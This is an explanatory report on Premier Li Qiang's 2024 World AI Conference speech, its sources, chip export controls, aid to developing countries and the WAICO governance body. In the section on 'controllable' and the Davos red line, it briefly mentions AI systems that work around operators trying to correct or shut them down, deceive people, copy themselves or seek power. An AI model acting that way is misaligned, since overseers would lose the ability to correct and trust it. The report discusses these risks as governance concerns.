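# Li Qiang's opening address at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai

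## The conference, the speech and the records of what was said

On 4 July 2024 Li Qiang, the premier of China, opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai with a speech on how countries should develop and govern artificial intelligence. He suggested that countries cooperate openly on innovation, help developing countries share in the benefits, and govern AI jointly so that it stays "safe, reliable, and controllable". The conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance the same day, and readers sometimes confuse it with the speech. The full text of the declaration is available, but the speech seems to be available only as an official summary and a few press quotations.

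### Li Qiang and the weight of a premier's speech

Li comes from Zhejiang province and joined the Communist Party in 1983. According to the World Economic Forum's online profile, *Li Qiang*, he sits on the Standing Committee of the Party's Political Bureau, the small group of leaders at the top of Chinese politics. Bloomberg Tax described him as "Beijing's No. 2 official" in *China Premier Warns of AI 'Monopoly' as US Effort Quickens* (2025). Xi Jinping, the president and head of the Party, ranks first.

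As premier, Li runs the State Council, China's central government. The National People's Congress' *Organic Law of the State Council of the People's Republic of China* (2024) puts the premier in charge of the council's work, so the ministries take direction from him. The State Council answers to the legislature, the National People's Congress. A conference speech does not change any law or spend any money. Even in domestic policy, a premier's ideas need support from above. In the same week, Trivium China wrote in *Premier Li touts new "AI + manufacturing" formula* (2024) that it expected incentives to follow if a slogan Li was promoting for factories won over Xi and other top leaders.

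A head of government can in principle bind a state by what he says. The United Nations International Law Commission accepts that such a declaration may be oral and addressed to the whole international community, but it creates an obligation only if it is made in "clear and specific terms". Li's speech, as officially reported, falls well short of that standard, because he talked about what "countries should" do and offered no sum, no date and no duty for China in particular. The speech set out a position that Chinese officials could repeat and that foreign governments could quote back to them.

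### The conference

WAIC is an annual conference and trade fair that began in 2018. Yuan (2025), in *World-Class Platform for AI Cooperation and Exchange*, a feature in the state newspaper China Daily, reported attendance of 72,000 at the first event. In 2024 the organisers lengthened the name to "World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance".

The list of hosts had changed too. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018) lists the 2018 hosts as the state planning commission, the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator, two national academies and the city government. The 2024 list from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO, 2024) begins with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which shows that the industry event had become partly diplomatic.

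The trade fair kept growing. It ran from 4 to 6 July, and *Premier Li calls for global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Global Times, 2024) reported more than 500 exhibiting companies, including Tesla and Microsoft. The People's Daily (2024), the Party's main newspaper, put attendance at more than 200,000. Two years later Xi gave the keynote himself, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion by specialists on Chinese technology policy.

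About 1,000 people heard Li's speech at the opening ceremony. Xinhua, the state news agency, worded this loosely in *Chinese premier urges consensus-building among countries on AI development* (2024), and a quick reader could take it to mean 1,000 foreign guests. Cao (2024), in *China urges consensus on global AI governance*, made clear that the figure covers Chinese and foreign participants together. Official accounts named three of the foreigners:

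- Luís Roberto Barroso, president of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court
- Dilma Rousseff, a former president of Brazil who now heads the New Development Bank, the lender that the BRICS countries set up
- Gerd Müller, director general of UNIDO

None of them was a serving head of government. Müller also spoke and warned that the AI gap between developed and developing countries was widening.

### The speech in outline

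The fullest official account in English is *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted late that evening. It is a readout, a government's published summary of an official's remarks, and it follows the address from start to finish in reported speech.

Li began with the letter Xi sent to the first WAIC in 2018 about how AI was bringing new momentum to the economy and changing the way people work and live. Li was Party secretary of Shanghai at the time and, according to He (2018) in *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world*, read the letter aloud to the conference. He then said that new technologies, business models and applications had since made AI an important force behind a new round of industrial change.

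He then named four areas in which AI raises difficulties: law, security, employment and ethics. Xi's earlier letter had listed the same four in the same order, with "government governance" as a fifth. The English readout calls them "challenges", but the Chinese term, 课题, is less alarming and means a topic or problem to work on. It appears in the opening of the Chinese readout, which is reproduced in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *教职工理论学习参考材料* (2024), a study digest for staff.

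Li then said that China had embraced the "intelligent revolution" while taking security and governance seriously. As evidence, he cited the Global AI Governance Initiative and a resolution on AI capacity-building, which China had proposed at the United Nations and the General Assembly had adopted three days earlier. Capacity-building here means helping a country gain the networks, computing power, data, skills and institutions it needs to use and govern AI.

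The three suggestions took up the rest.

1. **Innovation.** Li asked countries to do research together, let data cross borders, trade freely in equipment and connect their facilities. He also wanted more basic research and exchange of people, and stable supply chains.
2. **Inclusive development.** Countries should create an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI and help developing countries build capacity. Small firms and ordinary people should have access to AI services that are cheap and easy to take up.
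3. **Joint governance.** Countries should bring their strategies, rules and technical standards closer together and set up "an international mechanism with universal participation". The purpose was to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, and in line with human interests and values.

Much of this comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi announced on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for China's overseas infrastructure programme. The roughly two-page text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calls for AI that serves people and stays under human control, testing according to levels of risk, respect for national sovereignty, and equal rights to develop and use AI whatever a country's size or social system. It also backs discussions within the United Nations on an international institution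 to govern AI. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which is how Beijing usually refers to American export controls. China's ambassador to the UN had the text circulated to all member states (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The People's Daily later presented the 2024 conference as a step in carrying out the Initiative. The readout of Li's speech keeps the Initiative's positive proposals but reduces its open complaints to the phrase about a "non-discriminatory" environment.

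### The official readout and the press reports

No full Chinese text of the speech has been found. This is a little surprising, because the World Economic Forum's profile of Li links to a full text of the speech he gave nine days earlier at the "Summer Davos" meeting in Dalian. A recording of the Shanghai speech may well exist, given the size of the ceremony, but it is unclear whether a complete one is public.

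Press reports therefore matter more than they normally would for a speech by a head of government. Most of the extra material comes from three of them. AFP's *Chinese premier calls for international AI cooperation* (2024) is a wire story from Shanghai. The Turkish agency Anadolu ran a longer piece, which The Express Tribune published in Pakistan as *Chinese Premier warns* (2024). It draws at least partly on the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong daily. Semafor's *China tries to keep up with AI curve* (2024) is only two paragraphs long. A Korean report, The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Premier*, overlaps with Anadolu's. The table lists what appears in these reports but not in the readout.

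| What Li said, according to the press | Main report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| On the risks of AI, "No country can be an exception" | AFP | Anadolu, in The Express Tribune: "No country can stay out of it" |
| Countries need "more open mindsets", and each has its own strengths in technology, data and markets | AFP | None known |
| AI is the "common wealth of mankind" | Anadolu, in The Express Tribune | The Asia Business Daily: "common heritage of humanity" |
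| About 2.5 billion people are still offline | Anadolu, in The Express Tribune | The Asia Business Daily |
| Developing AI is like a sea voyage, with storms on the way | Semafor | None known |

There are good reasons to trust most of these. Business Recorder, another Pakistani paper, ran AFP's story as *Chinese premier calls for international AI cooperation* (2024), with a time stamp of 11:43am. The English readouts appeared at 19:08 and 22:50, so AFP was not working from them. Yet AFP quoted Li on data crossing borders, free trade in equipment and connected infrastructure, and the readout has the same three items in the same order. Anadolu's closing quotation, on building consensus and seizing opportunities, also closely matches a sentence in the readout. Most likely, whoever wrote the readout condensed Li's actual words. The readout therefore seems reliable for what it includes but of little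 help in working out what else he said.

The omissions from the official readout follow a pattern, though the sample is small. The readout keeps Li's proposals but mostly drops his complaint that many developing countries "have not really benefited" from AI and his warning that its risks would spare nobody, which makes him sound blander than he was. MLex also reported the point about countries left behind, in *Chinese premier calls for a more inclusive development of artificial intelligence* (2024), again before the English readouts were out.

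The exact wording of the press quotations deserves less trust because all of them are translations. "No country can be an exception" and "No country can stay out of it" are almost certainly the same Chinese sentence. The "common wealth" phrase varies even more. Yeni Şafak, in *No country can stay out of risks brought by AI* (2024), printed the same Anadolu story with "commonwealth of mankind", and the Korean report has "common heritage", a legal term that the law of the sea applies to the deep seabed. Without the Chinese text, the phrase is not a sound basis for a legal argument. The Korean report is also not strong corroboration for the 2.5 billion figure, since it calls the premier "Li Chang", confuses two United Nations resolutions, and may have relied on the same Hong Kong coverage as Anadolu.

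The official English translations are also inexact. The Foreign Ministry and Xinhua both have Li calling on countries to bridge the "digital divide", but the Chinese term is 智能鸿沟, "intelligence divide", as the wording of his three suggestions in China Daily's *推动人工智能共治共享,世界需要"中国方案"* (2024) shows. "Digital divide" usually refers to who has an internet connection and a device. An intelligence divide separates countries that benefit from AI from those that do not, and a country can be fully online and still be on the wrong side of it. The ministry translated 智能 literally in the previous suggestion, where 智能红利 became "intelligence dividend". Journalists mostly came closer to the original, with "AI divide" in MLex, "AI development gap" in Cao's report and "intelligence gap" in Anadolu's. In the translator's defence, Li's sentence does end with 数字包容, "digital inclusion".

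Semafor's item contains a different sort of error. It reports Li's remark that manufacturers should embrace AI more openly directly after his call for global cooperation, so most readers would assume that he said both in Shanghai. He very probably made the manufacturing remarks in neighbouring Jiangsu province. Semafor took its comment on them from Trivium China, which was still waiting to hear what Li would say at WAIC. Trivium dated the remarks to Wednesday 3 July, when Li was talking to officials in Jiangsu and visiting a maker of industrial robots. *Deeply Integrate AI With Real Economy*, a Porylo market news brief citing the Chinese outlet Yicai, also places them on the Jiangsu tour. The readout of the Shanghai speech has nothing on the subject.

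The sea voyage image is also uncertain, because Semafor is its only known source and the same short item merged two occasions into one. Li may well have used it at the opening ceremony, since exciting scenery and inevitable storms suit a speech about opportunities and risks. Still, of the five entries in the table, it needs the most care when quoted.

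## Open cooperation and help for developing countries

Li's first suggestion, that countries should "join forces", as AFP quoted him, rests on an ordinary argument for trade. Countries have different strengths in AI. One may lead in technology, another may hold unique data, and a third may offer a market big enough for companies to recover their costs. If they pool these strengths, they can innovate faster than they would alone. The measures Li listed follow fairly directly from this argument. Joint research and cross-border data flows let countries share expertise and data, and free trade in equipment lets them buy what they cannot make. Stable supply chains matter because a company will only build its products around a foreign part if it expects to keep getting that part.

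The argument works well for the total gain but leaves open who gets it and how they use it. Two countries can both grow richer by trading chips, but one may still give up its share of the gain because the other could use the chips to build better weapons, a worry that underlies American chip policy.

### The American chip controls

The United States had been restricting chip sales to China for almost two years when Li spoke. Rules of October 2022 required exporters to get a licence before selling China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, then made versions for China that fell just under the limits, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the rules to cover those too. The commerce secretary said the changes would close loopholes and keep China from developing AI for military use, Shi reported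 in *New US curbs on chip exports to China set to escalate battle*. The department revised the rules again in spring 2024. China objected that they added trade barriers and uncertainty for the whole chip industry, according to Digital Watch's *China blasts tightened US chip export controls, citing impact on global industry*.

AFP's report of the speech mentioned that Washington had more recently revoked licences for some chip exports, after the Chinese electronics company Huawei launched a computer with an Intel AI processor. AFP dated the revocations to April, but that was when Huawei launched the computer. The Commerce Department confirmed the revocations on 7 May, about eight weeks before the conference. Intel and Qualcomm were among the suppliers that lost licences.

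Against this background, "free trade in equipment" was easy to read as a request for chips and chipmaking machines. "Non-discriminatory", from Li's second suggestion, can be read in a similar way. In trade law it means a country treats all its trading partners alike, whereas the American rules depend on where the chip is going. China had already taken the chip rules to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. Li named no country, so this reading is an inference, but a safe one given the open complaints in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he cited.

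The American security case is that the same chip can train a customer service chatbot or a system for planning military strikes, and the seller can't control which after delivery, so the practical place to intervene is the point of sale. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies. According to an analysis from the Asia Society, an American research and cultural institute, his 2022 speeches also called for the United States to keep as large a lead over China as possible, rather than just stay some distance ahead as it had before. The two ideas are hard to reconcile, because if the aim is the largest possible lead, almost anything that helps Chinese AI becomes a candidate for control, not just a small number of technologies.

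China's reply targets this weakness. At WAIC in July 2026, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI and putting their own security above that of others, according to *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026), an Associated Press story on the site of the American public radio station WYSU. His objection is to how far the controls reach, which leaves room for some limits on security grounds.

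Whether the American controls reach too far depends partly on what they achieve. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says they have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds. The lead may be thin. Anthropic's best model scored only 2.7 percentage points above DeepSeek's in March 2026, according to a Stanford University finding cited in a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. Supporters can answer that the gap would be even smaller without the controls, but that is hard to test.

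### China's own restrictions

China restricts some of the same things that Li asked other countries to open up. Its Data Security Law of 2021 sets apart two categories of data, "important" and "core". Companies may send important data abroad only after a security assessment by the internet regulator. Core data, which bears on national security and the foundations of the economy, is subject to stricter rules. In March 2024 the regulator exempted most companies that send abroad ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year from the export procedures. This was a step in the direction Li recommended, though the state still decides which data is too important to leave the country freely.

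He also asked for more exchange of people. Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in May 2026 that some employees of Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private AI companies needed official approval before travelling abroad. Officials were selecting people based on their value to national technology priorities, including startup founders and senior researchers.

The most direct test came on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in a longer list that also covers biotechnology and solar power. The table combines the commerce ministry's published answers to reporters with two press accounts, Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) and PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security* (2026).

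| Treatment in the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Export banned | Large models trained on core data; AI agents built mainly for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work; AI that generates and mutates malicious code |
| Export restricted | Large models trained on important data, whatever their size; models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, have more than 2 trillion parameters or rank in the global top ten; agents above a set performance level; some AI chip designs |
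| Automatic licence | New open-source releases; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad; joint research using foreign resources; work on international standards |
| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; access to a model through apps, websites or programming interfaces |

The difference between the last two rows matters for open-source AI, where developers publish models for anyone to download and run. The controls no longer apply once a model is public, but a company would still need a licence before publishing a model above the thresholds, even if the ministry promises to grant it almost as soon as the company applies. The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day it appeared. Stan cites a report by a social media account linked to the state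 broadcaster CCTV that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them abroad.

Three months after Xi complained about overstretched security, his commerce ministry cited national security as a reason for its own export controls. The ministry describes the list as narrow and says that most AI technology will remain free to export. As written, the draft largely supports this. A programmer in Nairobi could still use a restricted Chinese model through an app or interface. By contrast, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, a restriction that PBS News says was later lifted. The Chinese draft also does not restrict the products that companies make with the listed technologies. China could keep "free trade in equipment" in the literal sense by selling the hardware while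 withholding the knowledge of how to make it.

"Non-discriminatory" is harder to reconcile with the draft. The ministry says the list targets no particular country, but in the same answers it offers easier exports for capacity-building and technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the Shanghai-based body China founded with 29 other countries in July 2026. A country outside WAICO would get less favourable treatment because of a diplomatic choice. Trade blocs often favour their members too, but this is close to what Beijing objects to in American policy.

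The motive is also unclear. The ministry stresses misuse, especially AI that writes malicious software. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's forum before the draft came out, could not tell whether talk of restrictions came from real worry about AI systems going wrong or from fear of losing technology and know-how. The draft supports both readings, since a ban on exporting malicious-code tools addresses misuse, while limits on chip design look more like protection of an industry.

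### What developing countries lack

Li's second suggestion has a moral premise as well as an economic one. According to The Express Tribune, he said that "true development is when everyone develops together". He proposed capacity-building, a term that covers several different kinds of help. A country may lack networks, computing power and data, affordable AI services, or a say in the rules, and help with one of these may do little for the others.

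Li said 2.5 billion people were offline, which is about three in ten of the world's population. They would need a network connection and a device before they could use the cheap AI services he asked for. They could benefit indirectly, for example if a clinic used AI to read scans or a weather office used it to issue storm warnings by radio, but somebody would have to pay for the clinic's connection and train its staff.

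Problems with computing power and data can affect even people who are already online. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at a centre for AI governance in Shanghai, argues that developing countries produce valuable local data but have too few computers to store, clean and train on it, so the data goes abroad for processing and the profits stay there. Yang (2026) reports his argument in the China Daily article *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*, along with the International Monetary Fund's index of how prepared countries are for AI, on which advanced economies score 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32.

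Jiang's point raises a problem for Li's first suggestion. If poorer countries lose out because their data goes abroad, freer data flows could make things worse unless those countries also get computing power of their own. Li asked for both, but trade in equipment only helps countries that can afford the equipment, and he did not say who would pay.

Cheap services are the form of help that Chinese companies are best placed to supply. WYSU reported that China's open-source models have appealed to users across the developing world as a cheaper alternative to American ones, most of which are closed. Supplying these models requires no aid budget, and commercial competition could deliver much of the help that governments would otherwise have to provide.

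Many developing countries also lack a say in the rules for AI. According to UN Trade and Development figures in Yang's article, 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the main global discussions on AI governance, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Li addressed participation mainly in his third suggestion, through an international mechanism open to all. In practice, having a say is connected to having expertise, because a government with no engineers or AI lawyers of its own would find it hard to influence the rules.

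### The United Nations resolution and the pledges after it

China's resolution on capacity-building, which Li cited in the speech, passed the UN General Assembly on 1 July 2024. According to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, the resolution calls on countries to share more technology, provide training data in more languages, narrow digital divides and guard against malicious use. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, including the United States. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in March, and its ambassador described the two resolutions as complementary.

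The resolution drew unusually broad support for that summer, but countries could easily support it because it is a recommendation. It does not oblige any country to pay for anything, and the United States could co-sponsor it without committing to relax any chip controls. Developing countries can still quote it when they ask for help.

Several Chinese initiatives followed within months. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that an AI centre for the BRICS countries opened in Beijing on 19 July 2024 and soon began asking companies and universities for examples of cooperation. At a forum on 29 July, China and representatives of more than 40 African countries published a digital cooperation plan that called for an AI centre. In September Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a UN summit. In it, China promises joint research,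 exchange programmes, AI literacy work and help with data resources, and supports joint assessments of AI risks. In December China set up a Group of Friends at the UN, an informal club of states that back a common cause. Concordia AI found few public details of what the group planned to do.

Xi made a more specific offer in July 2026. China would provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries over five years and give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI weather system that issues early warnings. The training offer improves on the 2024 speech because it can be counted, but it is small. Spread evenly over 130 developing countries, 1,000 places a year would be fewer than eight per country annually. That could still matter if the places go to people who will run a ministry's AI office or teach at a university. The weather system may do more for people who are offline, if national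 weather services can pass on the warnings.

There is much less evidence of delivery than of announcements. The BRICS centre exists and the action plan is public. The clearest practical result is a language model for Lao, which Chinese technology companies helped Laos to develop in 2025. Yang calls it the world's first large language model for Lao but gives no figures on how well it works or how many people use it, and China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the story. It is too early to judge the newer pledges, since a five-year programme announced in July 2026 had barely started by the end of the year.

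### Real help and dependence

Developing countries need help with AI, whatever China's motives for offering it. Carlos Correa, who heads the South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, told Yang that many of them are poorly equipped to govern AI or benefit from it, and he praised China's initiatives for putting development first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, said in the Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA that uncertainty over American export controls on Anthropic's Claude models gave China a chance to present itself as the more reliable partner.

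Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argued in DigiChina's forum that the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gives Beijing a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on the Chinese stack, meaning the chips, computing services, models and software that work together. She described WAICO as a way of moving developing countries onto it. Other kinds of software create dependence in the same way. A ministry trains its staff on one company's tools, adapts its records to them and buys servers that suit them, and after a few years switching would cost too much.

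Open-source models weaken this argument somewhat. A government that has downloaded a model can keep running it on its own machines and modify it, and neither the developer nor Beijing can take it back. Alex Gakuru, who directs a technology law centre in Kenya, goes further. He told Yang that the Lao model shows a country gaining control over its own language technology with Chinese help. But models go out of date quickly, and the next one may be above the thresholds in the October 2026 draft. Installing a restricted model on another country's systems would count as an export, so Beijing could have a say in whether that country gets the upgrade. The draft makes the worry Schaefer wrote about in July more concrete.

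Developing countries that don't depend on China for AI often have to depend on another supplier. In March 2026 the US Commerce Department invited American companies to form groups that would export complete packages of AI technology, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The centre, where Jiang works, is in Shanghai and hardly neutral, but the American programme is public. A developing country is probably better off with two competing suppliers than one, because it can bargain between them and avoid building everything on a single company's products.

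Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, accepts that China's offers carry weight in countries with no leading AI laboratory of their own, which is most of the world, but she questions how equal the cooperation would be. China presents itself as a fellow developing country, and she thinks this is increasingly hard to maintain as its economic power grows. At the 2024 conference itself, a Chinese deputy minister told the audience that the country had more than 4,500 AI companies and the world's second-largest computing capacity. Costigan also expects Beijing to put its political preferences ahead of its promises to respect other cultures. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters to rely less on Chinese technology. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. But Beijing claims Taiwan as its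 own territory, so its conduct there is a poor guide to how it would treat Laos or Kenya. A fairer test would be how Beijing responded if a partner country accepted Chinese help with a national model and then wanted the model to answer questions about Taiwan freely.

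## Safety, control and a worldwide governance body

Li's third suggestion was to make AI "safe, reliable, and controllable" through a body that all countries could join. The readout doesn't explain the goal or the body. Chinese officials have since said more about both, which shows what the phrases came to mean but doesn't prove what Li meant in 2024.

### "Safe, reliable, and controllable"

"Safe" translates 安全, which covers both safety and security. In English, safety usually concerns accidents and a system's own harmful behaviour, while security concerns attackers. Translators have to pick one, and their choices vary, so little can be concluded from which English word appears. Concordia AI noticed that the official English text of a major Party meeting later in July 2024 had AI "safety" where some earlier documents had "security". In the official English version of *Joining Hands to Build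 a Just and Equitable System*, his speech to the 2026 conference, Xi (2026) asked for AI that is "secure and controllable" in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in another.

"Reliable" (可靠) is the easiest of the three terms. A reliable system consistently does what its users expect, including in conditions its developers did not test. It can still be harmful, since a program that writes working malware on every attempt is also reliable.

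"Controllable" (可控) is much harder to define. Rebecca Arcesati notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that in Chinese policy the word may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as well as to human control over the system. A ministry could run a Chinese model on Chinese chips, out of reach of any foreign supplier, and still be unable to predict what the model will do. The English readout also applies all three adjectives to "the development of AI" rather than to individual systems. A government might think development was under control because it could steer the industry, even if some of the industry's products didn't work as intended.

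Three cases show how far the phrase stretches.

In China, the everyday meaning of unsafe AI is a chatbot that gives answers censors forbid. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots have had to register them with the government, and Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. Before approving a model, regulators get access to it and test it with a bank of questions. The February 2024 technical document behind the questions deals mainly with discrimination, commercial violations and content that violates "core socialist values". An official in Li's audience might well have thought of these tests. But the readout does not mention content, and countries disagree about what to ban, so this interpretation of safety depends on knowing Chinese practice.

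The readout most clearly covers a case such as a model helping a hacker break into a water company's network. Such a break-in counts as a failure of 安全 whether the term is translated as "safety" or "security", and Li named security, which includes hacking, as one of the four areas in which AI raises difficulties.

"Controllable" could also mean that a system does not work around its operators when they try to correct it or shut it down. The readout does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control, and the Chinese term has enough other meanings that the phrase alone does not show whether Li meant this. The best support for this reading is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Li cited and which calls for AI to stay under human control. Chinese standards officials also knew of the problem. Their February document mentioned deception and self-replication as long-term risks, and in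 September 2024 the same committee published a framework that discussed loss of control directly.

### The red line at Davos

Li had been blunter about human control six months earlier, when he gave a long answer to a question about China's role in governing AI after his speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January 2024. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #9*, he said that humans must control machines and that this was a red line no one should ever cross. That statement applies much more directly to a system that resists its operators than anything in the Shanghai readout does.

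Li most likely did not repeat the red line. The readout may have edited it out, since it also omitted his warning that AI's risks would spare no country. But the reporters who picked up that warning would probably have mentioned a red line too, and none of the known press reports does.

Concordia AI found no new policy in Li's Davos remark, and Li did not explain what crossing the line would look like. Scientists from China and the West were more specific when they met in Beijing that March. They listed five things AI systems should never do: copy themselves autonomously, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. The Chinese government took its most concrete step on human control that year in November, when it agreed with the United States to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

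### Safety on the agenda in 2024

Safety got more room at the 2024 conference than the year before. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance out of 107, against 10 out of 133 in 2023. The share rose from under 8 percent to 14 percent, partly because there were fewer forums overall. The count does not show whether the speakers discussed censorship, hacking or systems that escape control. Concordia AI works on AI safety, has an interest in the subject's growth, and ran one of the forums itself.

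More than 30 countries discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety at a ministerial roundtable. This is better evidence of official interest because governments had to send representatives, but it is unclear whether they agreed on any bottom lines.

AI safety was clearly rising on the official agenda when Li spoke, though his brief treatment of it in Shanghai understates this. The strongest evidence came two weeks later, when the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years to set domestic goals, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" and placed the subject alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. This is stronger evidence than a conference panel because ministries have to act on a plenum decision.

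### A mechanism with "universal participation"

Until then, the best-known meetings on the risks of advanced AI had been invitation-only summits. The European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The next summit was in Seoul in May 2024. Most developing countries attended neither.

A governance body open to every country would have practical benefits. If 30 countries ban a dangerous use of AI, a criminal group can move its servers to a country that hasn't. Governments are also more likely to apply rules that they helped to write. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, describes a case from 2026 in which flaws in widely used open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries. The response came late because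 each country had its own rules for reporting and disclosing such flaws.

Requiring worldwide agreement makes rules slower to negotiate and less strict. The same essay concedes that a single global technical standard can take years to negotiate, while the technology changes from month to month. If every government has to agree, the rules can be no stricter than the least willing government will accept. The few countries that train the most powerful models could probably agree on stricter rules, and that deal would cover most of the systems able to cause a catastrophe. It would have less authority with other countries, and Qing Yuan attacks "small circles" that bypass the United Nations.

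A universal body might also give safety less priority than Li's phrase suggests. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the first meeting of all its members on the subject, in Geneva in July 2026 and received more than 1,500 submissions. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that most non-government groups ranked safety first, but governments put capacity-building first. Governments that lack computers and engineers understandably want those before limits on models they cannot build.

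The readout gives almost no detail about the mechanism's design. Li did not say whether it would include companies and scientists as well as states, or whether it could inspect laboratories or only give advice. He also did not say how it would relate to the UN, although the Global AI Governance Initiative had favoured discussions within the UN. He asked countries to "promote the establishment" of such a mechanism but did not offer to host one.

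### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China made that offer a year later, when Li proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the same conference on 26 July 2025, as Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reported. Li did not want a handful of governments and companies to keep AI for themselves, according to Sobhan's *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025). A Foreign Ministry official, Ma Zhaoxu, said the body would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

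The founding countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi opened that year's conference. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, gives the most complete list of members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

| Region, as SESEC groups them | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
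| Asia | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

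The sources disagree slightly on how many countries signed. SESEC lists 29 original signatories including China, whereas Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, wrote that 29 countries signed alongside China. By November the Foreign Ministry referred to 38 founding members, one more than SESEC's 37. Either another country had signed or the ministry was counting differently.

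The United States, Britain, Japan and India have not joined WAICO, nor has any member of the European Union. Britain, Japan and India belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in late 2025 to work on AI supply chains. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members hold nearly half of the world's territory and population, but their share of the population is about 40 percent, and China accounts for much of that. WAICO has about a fifth as many members as the UN.

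WAICO's known powers are modest. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups, but SESEC's account of the agreement lists no power to inspect models or punish a member. WAICO's first work priority is capacity-building, followed by matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and then supporting the UN. The priorities do not include the guidelines that Ma expected to come first. WAICO therefore looks more like a response to Li's second suggestion, on help for developing countries, than to his third.

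WAICO is separate from the UN but follows the purposes of the UN Charter. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called the body a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society describes two views of how WAICO's work overlaps with the UN's. In the first, China wants to set standards and create dependence before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the second, WAICO's training and computing plans closely match a fund that Guterres has proposed, and the two could merge their efforts. Graylin thinks the first is right about China's intent and the second about what WAICO will do, so he recommends that outsiders take part as observers. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum, points out that China's earlier attempts to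 found technology governance bodies have not been very successful. She wants a broader range of countries to sign before she believes this one is making progress.

WAICO was still not operating in early November 2026. The National People's Congress Standing Committee (2026) decided on 6 November to ratify the agreement. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China was "taking the lead to ratify" and wanted to get the organisation "up and running" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026).

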